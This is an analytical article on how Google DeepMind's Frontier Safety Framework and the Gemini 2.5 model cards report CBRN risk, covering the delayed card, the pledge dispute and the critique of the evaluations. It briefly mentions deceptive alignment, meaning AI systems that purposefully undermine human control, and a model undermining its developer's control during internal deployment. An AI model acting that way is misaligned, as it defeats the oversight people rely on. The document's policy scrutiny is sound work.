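# How Google DeepMind reported CBRN risk and safeguards in the Gemini 2.5 model cards

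## The framework, its CBRN threshold and the promises to publish

Gemini 2.5 is a family of AI models that Google released in 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops the models and tests the strongest ones for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, including with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google published the results in model cards, short documents that describe a model's design, performance, limits and safety. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after the model and did not include these results, but a later version did. On 1 August 2025 Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning model in the family. Google disclosed in this card that the model had reached an early-warning mark for CBRN weapons, and that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the danger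 level itself.

Readers need to know the policy that defines the marks and levels to understand those statements, and the argument about the statements depends on what Google had promised to publish.

### How version 2.0 works

The policy is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), or FSF. Version 1.0 dates from 17 May 2024. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced it, the company called the risks it addressed "beyond the reach of present-day models". Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, applied to Gemini 2.5. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have since replaced it. The framework is voluntary, and much of it is worded as intentions. Google DeepMind "intends" to test and "aims" to share information, and the company warns that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

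Version 2.0 covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse by people: CBRN, cyberattacks, and machine learning R&D, where someone might use a model to speed up AI development to a destabilising rate. The fourth is deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. Version 1.0 had a narrower biosecurity domain in place of CBRN, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy texts.

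Google DeepMind sets one or more critical capability levels (CCLs) in each domain. A CCL is a capability level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set these levels, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause the harm, then asks what minimal set of capabilities the model would need. A model behind excellent filters can still be at a CCL, because the level describes what the model could do without them. Google DeepMind calls its levels conservative and concedes that nobody knows how far they would translate into real-world harm.

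Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a CCL. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which flags when a CCL may be reached before the next round of tests. The testers equip the model with scaffolding (tools and software around the model) so that they also measure systems that people are likely to build on it later. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the clearest account of the reasoning. The thresholds are "significantly below the actual CCLs", and if a model stays under one, Google assumes that no model will reach the CCL before the next regular test. On this basis, its tests of Gemini 2.0 gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL, and in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) it relied on the Pro results for Flash, a less capable model.

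All of this holds only if capabilities do not leap between tests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption approximate continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind paper that the Pro card cites on this point. They assume that general capability will not make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They explicitly set no limit on how much progress can happen in a calendar year. But tests are scheduled by calendar time, so continuity alone cannot show that the interval between them is short enough. Google DeepMind's remedy is to test more often or move the alert threshold if the pace of progress reduces the safety buffer, and to test again after any exceptional jump. That seems sensible, but outsiders cannot check it because version 2.0 gives no values for the alert thresholds or the interval between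 tests.

### After an alert, and after a CCL

When a model reaches an alert threshold, version 2.0 commits Google DeepMind to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to analyse the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". Google DeepMind then uses this work to draw up a response plan, which a corporate governance body has to review and approve. The framework lists three bodies within the company that could fill this role: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

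The contents of the plan are fairly open. It may consist only of extra testing if the model is still far from the CCL, or it may include pausing deployment or further development if the available safeguards look insufficient. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold in the cyber domain without reaching the CCL, Google responded with a plan to test more often and speed up its mitigations.

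Reaching the CCL itself calls for stronger measures, starting with security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove its safeguards. For the CBRN level, Google DeepMind recommends security at roughly level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, because it considers low-resourced actors unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. But a better-equipped thief could steal the weights and post them online, where low-resourced actors would find them, and Google DeepMind writes in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging.

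Google DeepMind then prepares for deployment by developing safeguards against the capability in question: refusal training, filters and detection for misuse, and procedures for responding to misuse. It tests how robust the safeguards are and presents the results in a safety case. A governance body must find the case adequate before the model is released into "general availability". After release, the company updates the case as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and new threat models reveal problems.

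A footnote defines general availability as public deployment for production use, without significant restrictions on users or uses. On a literal reading, Google could release a model as "experimental", or only to some customers, before the safety case is reviewed. This matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro was first released to the public as "Experimental" and then as "Preview". Google says its Responsibility and Safety Council made those release decisions, so there was internal review, but the framework did not require a finished safety case at that stage.

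Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the severe risks tied to a model's CCLs have been reduced to an appropriate level. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. In an inability case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so needs no special safeguards. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability but argues that the safeguards hold, using evidence from people who tried to defeat them. Since real attackers may put in far more effort than a company's testers, Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened version of them. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards.

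The red-teamed case is harder to make. Shah and colleagues admit that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to access a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to establish how that difficulty relates to overall risk. "Appropriate" also has no agreed meaning. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies frontier AI risks, compared company frameworks and noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

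Version 2.0 prescribes the safety-case process for models "reaching a CCL". It does not require the full process when a model has passed the alert threshold and Google DeepMind cannot tell whether it has reached the CCL, even though an inability case is then hard to sustain. The company's next steps then depend on the response plan, which it does not promise to publish.

### CBRN Uplift Level 1

The framework sets a single critical level for CBRN, called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it when it can help a low-resourced actor "significantly" with dual-use scientific protocols, and when this help would substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Almost every term in this definition needs interpreting, and Google DeepMind gives little guidance.

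The framework does not specify a budget, head count or level of training for the low-resourced actor. Google DeepMind narrows the term somewhat by contrasting such actors with the "fairly well-resourced" attackers in one of its cyber levels. The CBRN level is evidently not about state weapons programmes. A model that helped only experienced specialists in a funded laboratory might fall outside it, even if that help were alarming.

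Dual-use protocols are scientific procedures that serve legitimate research but could also be used for a weapon. The framework does not quantify "significantly", "substantial" or "mass casualty event". It explains the last term only in a footnote, which gives a self-replicating agent as an example. That example fits only the biological category of CBRN, so a contagious pathogen seems to be the leading worry, even though the level formally covers all four categories.

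The same footnote fixes the baseline, and this may be the most consequential part of the definition. Google DeepMind compares the actor who has the model with the same actor using no generative AI at all. It follows that a model does not escape the level because its predecessor, or a competitor's product, already gave similar help. (The market does count elsewhere. Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that have done no demonstrable harm.) Other levels have other baselines, and some have firmer yardsticks:

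| Misuse level in version 2.0 | What the model must make possible | Baseline | Recommended RAND security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | No generative AI | 2 |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Drastically cheaper end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security | None given | 2 |
| Cyber Uplift 1 | High-impact attacks at a tenth of the cost or resources, or less | AI technology and tools of 2024 | 2 |
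| Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1 | Substantially faster AI progress, for example doubled | Rates of 2020 to 2024 | 3 |
| Machine Learning R&D Autonomy 1 | Full automation of AI research and development at competitive cost | Humans with AI tools | 4 |

A tenfold saving is hard to measure, but it is a defined quantity. The CBRN level requires evaluators to judge whether a model's help was significant, and two evaluators could disagree about that even if they agreed on everything the model told a tester.

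### Who learns of a result

Version 2.0 does not require Google DeepMind to tell the public that a model has reached an alert threshold, or even a CCL. If Google DeepMind judges that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities where this will facilitate safe AI development. That information may include test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality. Under this rule, a company that believes its safeguards work would have nothing to report. Google DeepMind "may also consider" informing other outside organisations.

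The public therefore depends on documents that Google issues under other headings. Google researchers proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, with fields such as intended use, metrics, training data and ethical considerations but none for dangerous capabilities. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) compares the cards to nutrition labels and describes them as summaries of the company's technical reports. Those reports are longer, and the Flash card describes them as "similar to academic papers". Google publishes one per model family. It put off the Gemini 2.5 technical report until the series became generally available, so the early cards came out before the report they were meant to summarise.

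Anthropic and OpenAI call their public safety document for a model a system card. Outsiders often use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably. The Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) uses both terms for the same thing, and the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue, lists Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a system card.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

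Two earlier promises arguably obliged Google to publish its results, even if the framework did not. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The sixth commitment in the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to publish a report on every significant new model that a company releases to the public, provided that the model is "within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's main weaknesses, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should also cover dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Under the first commitment, the companies also promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical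 and radiological risks in their red-teaming, and to disclose their red-teaming procedures.

A model is "within scope" if it is more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which the White House illustrated with mid-2023 systems such as GPT-4 and Google's own PaLM 2. That frontier could be read as fixed in 2023 or as rising with each release. Nolan and Kahn seem to treat it as fixed, since they describe it as the state of the art "at the time", and they conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. The change of president did not end the pledge, because the companies intended it to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

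The commitment has no deadline. In the preamble, the White House describes a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and it includes publishing the test results in that duty. This favours publishing a report at or near launch but does not quite require it.

The second promise came at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that 16 companies, including Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close its models came to them and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if it could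 not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, and an explanation of how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks.

The Seoul exception is wider than the one from 2023. It lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the transparency pledge limited for this reason. The companies should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, which for Google means the United States. This goes further than Google DeepMind's own disclosure rule, which applies only to an unmitigated and material risk, although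 the Seoul text qualifies the duty with "as appropriate".

Whether Google broke these promises was disputed in the spring of 2025. Under the exceptions, a company can keep a biological test question or the dangerous part of a model's answer secret and still comply with both texts. The exceptions give Google much weaker grounds for not disclosing whether it had run the tests at all, or how close a model had come to a threshold.

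## March to August 2025: a late first card and the dispute over broken promises

### Three weeks without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 under the label "Experimental", without a model card. Kavukcuoglu (2025) described the model in the announcement post, *Gemini 2.5*, as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. Despite the label, people could use the model from the start in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, VentureBeat reported. Within days, Google had also opened it to the app's hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

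Criticism began the same week. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help bad actors build biological weapons, and the newsletter asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it was better than those models, carried the same risk. A higher benchmark score does not prove that a model is more dangerous, but without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had checked for this risk. Google DeepMind had not replied to the newsletter's questions by publication.

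On 2 April, in one of Google's first explanations, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone pre-release testing, "including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". The statement did not mention the FSF's early warning evaluations, and because the word "including" meant the list might be incomplete, readers could not tell whether Google had run them.

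The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different kind of answer, which TIME later recounted. She said Google had already run safety tests, and that the model had no report because it was an experimental release. She added that Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and that it would publish a card with the test results at the production launch.

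This explanation became less convincing on 4 April, when Google moved the model into "public preview" for developers, with paid tiers, as announced in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The free version had allowed developers 25 requests a day. Paying developers could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily maximum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). Google was now selling access to a model that it had also given to a very large number of people for free, but it didn't publish a card for another 12 days. It could still say that it was keeping to what Doshi had said, because a preview was not a production launch.

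Nolan and Kahn also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US AI Safety Institute, the government bodies that test advanced models. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini. It had not answered the question when their article appeared on 9 April, and its failure to answer became a large part of the later complaint.

### The card of 16 April

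Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) put the card's length at six pages, while TIME put it at eight. A copy saved on 19 April has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last of which contains little more than a short list of mitigations.

Much of the card has nothing to do with safety. Google outlines the model's architecture, training data and hardware, then gives a full page to a table comparing its performance with five competing models. These scores are absolute, so a reader can see that Gemini got 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and that OpenAI's o3-mini got 79.7%. For safety, Google published five scores, and it gave each one only as a change from an older model of its own, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002:

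| Automated evaluation | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | Meaning of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −3.6% | Fewer violations of content policy |
| Multilingual safety | −2.1% | Fewer violations of content policy |
| Image-to-text safety | −4.2% | Fewer violations of content policy |
| Tone | +5.70% | Better tone when refusing |
| Instruction following | +12.60% | Better at following instructions while remaining safe |

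All five scores improved, but the table doesn't show how safe the model is, because Google describes the figures as absolute percentage changes and does not publish the starting values. A fall of 3.6 points could mean that a violation rate went from 4% to 0.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%. Google also notes that the scores come only from automated tests, not from human evaluation or red-teaming.

For CBRN, these tests have a more basic problem than missing baselines. They measure how often the model breaks Google's content policies, which depends largely on how well Google has trained it to refuse. Critical capability levels don't take refusals into account, so a model could reach one while scoring perfectly on all five lines of the table.

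Google mentions the FSF once in the body of the card, in a list under "Ethics and Safety" of the kinds of evaluation and review that took place before release. The bullet reads "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations according to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework". Google gives no result, does not name the risk domains and does not mention CBRN weapons anywhere in the document. Still, the bullet is a written claim by Google that it ran these tests before release, and the spokesperson's list of 2 April had not included them.

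TechCrunch reported that the card did not mention the FSF, but the copy of 19 April has a bullet that does. That copy is still dated 16 April, so either TechCrunch overlooked the bullet or Google added it within three days without changing the date. Which of these happened is of limited importance, because readers could learn from the bullet only that the tests existed.

The list of mitigations is equally general and would apply to almost any chatbot with little change. Google lists the filtering of training data, three standard kinds of training (including reinforcement learning from feedback), its safety policies, and filters in the finished product. It does not say which danger each item addresses or how well it works. The main safety limitations Google acknowledges both involve excess caution. The model refuses too often and can sound "preachy" when it does.

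Besides the technical report, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". It kept that promise quickly, replacing the card on 28 April with a 17-page version that included the FSF results. This was 34 days after the model was first released to the public.

### The first critics and Google's replies

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had criticised Google before the card appeared. He told Nolan and Kahn that companies that could not keep even their most basic transparency promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute contrasted the AI industry with car and aircraft makers, who could not bring a product to market first and look into its safety later.

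Bankston called the card "meager documentation" and part of a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Kahn and Nolan reported. He was most worried that it lacked results from tests such as red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. He thought this suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release and might not have finished it even by 16 April. But he allowed that Google might instead have done the tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all users.

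It is unclear which of these was right. Doshi's statement and the bullet in the card both suggest that the tests were finished, but both come from Google, and neither gave a date or a result. The update of 28 April rules out the strict version of Bankston's alternative, since Google published the results while the model was still in preview. It is consistent with tests that ended in March or in late April. If Google had the results on 16 April, it is hard to see why it published a card without them, unless the writing and internal approval took longer, which is quite plausible.

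Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also commented on the card in TechCrunch. *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, a short IAPS notice about the article, linked his remarks to growing concern about risk disclosure and public accountability.

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and said that Google would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as models adapted for coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. The model card partly addresses this concern, because it applies the once-per-family rule to the technical report and puts reports on dangerous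 capabilities on a separate schedule. The card did not include that schedule or specify whether each variant would get its own tests.

Other AI companies also published late or gave little detail. Kahn and Nolan described Meta's card for Llama 4 as similar in length and detail to Google's, and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. TIME found that OpenAI took 22 days to publish the report for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took with its first card.

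### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI systems, kept the dispute going after Google published the results. On 30 June it demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office with a much narrower demand, that Google keep the promises it had already made, as the group explains in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). Its volunteers also wrote to their representatives in parliament. On 29 August its British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The list has since grown to 63 and includes members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

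PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Its signatories object that Google released the model without a safety report, that the model card which followed lacked any real detail on external testing, and that Google would not tell journalists whether government agencies had taken part. They also reject the defence that the release was "experimental", arguing that a company has deployed a model "in every meaningful sense" if anyone on the internet can use it.

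They demand that Google define deployment to include any publicly accessible model and publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models. They also want Google to name the government agencies and independent parties that tested each release and give the dates of their tests. The letter does not mention the results that Google had added on 28 April, so a reader who relied only on the letter would think that Google had disclosed less than it had.

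A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The spokesperson described the safety checks on Google's models as rigorous, said that AISI and other outside testers carried out some of them, and added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

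Google named three of its outside testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that AISI had received the model, but only after the release of 25 March. The spokesperson had presented AISI's checks as part of Google's development process, yet the institute could not have influenced the decision to give the model to the public. Its findings might still have informed later decisions, such as the one to make the model generally available. AISI's late access does not prove that no outside tester had early access, although some supporters of the letter drew that conclusion, because a company may well deal with a private contractor before it deals with a government. Google could have ended the speculation by saying when each tester received the model, but TIME's article does not give those dates.

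### Did Google break a promise?

Neither set of pledges exempts experimental releases. That distinction comes from Google's own framework, which ties the review of a safety case to general availability. The White House text covers "all new significant model public releases", and it is hard to argue that a model in a free app used by hundreds of millions of people has not been publicly released. The Seoul commitments refer to "deploying" a model without defining the word, which gives Google slightly more room to argue that an experimental release doesn't count. Even so, Doshi's explanation is a weak reading of the pledges, though it does describe Google's usual practice.

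The 16 April card also fell short of the White House pledge on content. Google had promised to discuss societal risks such as bias and to report the results of adversarial testing. The card does not discuss societal risks, and it lists red-teaming as an activity without giving any results. Its only information on dangerous capabilities is the single bullet about the FSF. Google is unlikely to have considered those results too dangerous to publish, because it published them 12 days later, on 28 April. If Google kept this pledge at all, it did so no earlier than that date.

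The hardest part of the dispute is whether that was too late, because neither text sets a deadline. According to the White House text, the reports are meant to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no card to help them do so. This is a good argument based on the purpose of the promise, but Google can reply that it never agreed to a date.

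The case against Google is much stronger under some clauses of the Seoul text than under others. In the first commitment, companies promise to assess risks before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators or their home governments. AGORA's copy of the text defines a company's home government by where its headquarters are, so Google's is the American government, even though its AI laboratory is in London. Google therefore did not breach the wording of this clause by giving the model to AISI late, although this fits poorly with the purpose of a summit that the British government co-hosted. PauseAI seems to accept this. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background paper to the letter, it accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this commitment.

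Its other charge is that Google "explicitly violated" the eighth commitment, under which companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. This is the strongest point against Google, because the clause has no "as appropriate" and no exception of its own for commercial secrets, and a company could satisfy it by stating that no government had taken part. Google instead left a direct question unanswered in April. On 28 April it disclosed that it had used external testers but did not name them, and PauseAI found no names in later technical reports up to June. Google named the testers only in late August, in reply to a journalist.

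On this commitment the accusation seems fair. The clause specifically gives governments as an example of outsiders, and for five months Google did not tell the public whether any government had tested its most capable model, which is hard to call an explanation. Google has a defence here too, because the clause does not require names and can be read as asking for a general account of how a company works with outsiders, not a new one for every model. On that reading, the mention of external testers on 28 April might be enough.

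Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows the safety practices of AI companies, was unconvinced by the letter when it appeared. He noted that neither the commitment to report capabilities publicly nor the White House pledge required Google to do so on the day of release. He thought Google might have broken its commitment to assess risks before deployment, but this depended on what "assess" means and on facts he did not have at hand. He also considered Google an odd target, because he ranked it third at worst among AI companies for publishing evaluation results, with Meta and xAI far behind.

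Defenders of the letter answered that a promise to inform the public implies informing it in time to be useful. If Google had meant "within two months", they said, it could have written that when it signed. Their main concern was that the delay suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, when it had clearly promised pre-deployment testing. After they pointed him to PauseAI's background paper, Stein-Perlman agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but said that perhaps he did not care much about those particular commitments.

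Regardless of how any pledge was worded, he also thinks the public launch is a bad time to require disclosure. One of his reasons is that most of the risk comes from internal deployment, when a company uses a powerful model itself before anyone outside has access, so a report at launch comes too late for that risk. This argument is persuasive for dangers such as a model that undermines its developer's control or speeds up AI research inside the company. It is much less persuasive for CBRN Uplift Level 1, which concerns low-resourced actors. Unless someone steals the model, these actors get access when the company releases it, so the launch is a natural time to ask what the tests found.

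A strict launch-day rule would still have drawbacks. One participant in the same discussion preferred a deadline of one month after release, arguing that a launch-day deadline would lead companies to rush their evaluations and push safety staff to set poor priorities. Under a one-month rule, Google's first card would have been on time and its FSF results a few days late. The parliamentarians' second demand is compatible with such a rule, because they ask Google to commit to a specific timeline, not necessarily to publish every report on release day.

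## April to June 2025: the CBRN results for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google revised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on 9 May, eleven days after adding the FSF results, to cover a newer version of the model. The revised card describes two versions, the "Experimental" model of 25 March and the "Preview" model of 6 May. Google's own CBRN results all come from the March model. Google concluded that the model had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1.

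Google scored the model on multiple-choice questions and had experts judge its answers to open-ended questions. Outside testers also looked for CBRN risks, but Google left their findings out of the model card.

### The multiple-choice tests

Google published scores on three benchmarks from outside organisations, which it split into six sets of questions:

| Benchmark | Set of questions | Subject |
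|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (an early version) | Single-choice questions | Practical virology |
| LAB-Bench | ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols |
| LAB-Bench | SeqQA | DNA and protein sequences |
| LAB-Bench | Cloning Scenarios | Molecular cloning work |
| WMDP | Biology | Stand-ins for knowledge useful for biological weapons |
| WMDP | Chemistry | Stand-ins for knowledge useful for chemical weapons |

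WMDP, which Google misspells as "WDMP" in the card, is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Google shows the scores in a chart. In the text it reports only that scores have tended to rise from model to model, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did statistically better than the next best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark.

Google ran each benchmark 100 times, shuffled the answer choices, and reported the average share of correct answers. It did this because a model's answers vary from run to run, and because a model may favour an option for its position in the list. The average is more reliable than a single run, but it doesn't show how consistent the model is, which matters for misuse. A model that always gets the same 60% of the questions right scores 60%, and so does a model that gets each question right six times out of ten. A user could get almost every correct answer from the second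 model by asking each question many times and taking the most common reply.

These questions are meant to show that a model lacks a capability. Google assumes that the kind of knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that can't answer them properly is less likely to be able to cause it. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to low scores. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but it does mean that evaluators can no longer cite the model's ignorance as evidence that it is safe.

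Since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its predecessors on every benchmark, Google had less evidence of inability for it than for any earlier Gemini model. It is hard to judge how much evidence was left, because Google gives neither a score that it would treat as a failure nor a human score for comparison. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, an online critique of how companies test for dangerous capabilities, also notes the missing human comparison and suggests that the model does better than human experts on at least some of the six sets. If that is right, those sets can't support a claim of inability.

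### The open-ended questions

The verdict therefore rests mostly on the open-ended questions, and *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* interprets the card the same way. Google asked the model about individual steps in a longer path to harm, covering biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a non-expert might ask, while others would mostly take someone with a PhD and many years of experience to pose or answer correctly. The scenarios varied in the type of actor, the equipment and the intended harm. Experts in each domain then assessed the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and how far someone could act on them.

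Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompts as earlier models, which makes the comparison fairly clean. The newer model's answers were often more detailed and accurate. In certain domains, which Google does not name, some answers were more technically precise and "potentially actionable". But fixed prompts may understate what a newer model can do for someone who adapts their questions to it.

Experts can catch flaws that wouldn't show up in a multiple-choice test, such as a procedure that sounds right but leaves out a crucial detail. But it is hard to tell how far to rely on their judgement here, because Google doesn't publish the number of questions or graders, the scoring rules, or how often the graders disagreed. It could publish all of this without helping an attacker. Google also doesn't state whether the experts used a version of the model that had been through refusal training. If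 they did, its answers may have omitted dangerous details, making the model look less capable than it is.

The largest gap is in chemistry, where Google acknowledges that it ran no open-ended internal tests, although it says its outside testers covered chemical risks. Biology is therefore the only CBRN category with published internal results from both methods. Chemistry has one set of multiple-choice questions, and the radiological and nuclear categories have only the experts' assessment.

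Despite these gaps, Google was more open than most developers at the time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which examines reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, counts the Gemini 2.5 Pro report among the most detailed of that spring.

### Google's verdict

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accurate and detailed technical knowledge could lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages of certain paths to harm. The model brought together scattered procedures and filled in gaps, which gave "incremental uplift" over what people could readily find by searching open sources. But it did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", so Google found that the model had not crossed the CCL.

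Google needed an argument like this because nobody can directly measure the increase in ability that defines the CCL. Google seems to assume that low-resourced actors fail at a few difficult steps, so help with the easier ones changes little. This is plausible, since good advice on the easier steps is of limited use to someone who cannot carry out the difficult ones.

"Consistently or completely" is a demanding standard, though. An attacker who gets past a bottleneck on one attempt in five is better off than one who never does, especially if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise. Google's wording also varies. In the verdict, the model does not get people through "key bottleneck stages", while in the results of the open-ended questions, it does not get them through "all key bottleneck steps". Under the second wording, a model could help with most of the bottlenecks and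 still stay below the CCL. Google doesn't say how many bottlenecks there are, or whether the model helped with any of them. It has good reason not to name them, but giving a rough count would carry much less risk.

The word "incremental" is also a judgement. Google describes no experiment comparing people who used the model for a task with people who attempted the same task without it, so it has no measurement of uplift to report.

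Google adds that many of the concepts and outputs were already accessible through Gemini 2.0, in some cases with a single prompt. This is somewhat reassuring about how much risk the new model added, but it should not affect the verdict, because the FSF's baseline is an actor with no generative AI.

Stein-Perlman quotes the bottleneck argument in his 9 June post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His general complaint is that companies report strong results on dangerous-capability tests without explaining why they still consider the models safe. This applies only in part to Google, which did give a reason but did not publish enough of the experts' findings for anyone to judge whether the reason was good.

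### The version of 6 May

Google reported no new internal CBRN tests for the 6 May version. In the summary table, it listed that version's key result as "N/A" but gave both versions the verdict "CCL not reached". In the text, it more cautiously called the May version "unlikely" to reach a CCL. The cautious wording is the accurate one, because Google was inferring the May version's result from tests of the March version.

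Google sets the alert threshold below the CCL to leave a safety buffer. If a model is below the threshold, and the buffer is larger than the most that models can improve before the next regular test, then no model that Google develops before that test can reach the CCL. Google reported that the March model had not reached the CBRN alert threshold. The May version followed six weeks later, so Google relied on the buffer to infer that it had not reached the CCL either.

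Outsiders can't check the argument in general without Google's values for these quantities, but they can partly check it for this update because the card gives ordinary benchmark scores for both versions. The May version scored higher than the March version on coding (75.6% against 70.4% on LiveCodeBench). It scored slightly lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (83.0% against 84.0%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions (17.8% against 18.8%). A large jump in biology is therefore unlikely, and the inference seems reasonable for this update.

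The argument would be less convincing after a series of updates. The May version has no CBRN test result of its own, so Google can't start a new buffer from it, and every later version has to fit within the buffer that began with the March model. The argument also fails if the tests understated what the March model could do, because a model that only appears to be below *A* may already be close to *L*.

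For CBRN, even the type of alert threshold is unclear. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, dated 17 June, describes the threshold for machine learning R&D as a specific average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Google set that score above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people especially easily on short tasks that need little context. Readers could not have inferred this from the general statement that alert thresholds are "significantly below" the CCLs. Google has given no comparable description of the CBRN threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached in August, so the alert could depend on a test score, expert judgement or both.

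### The cyber alert

Google could not use the continuity argument for Cyber Uplift Level 1, because the March model had already reached that alert threshold. Google reported no other alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

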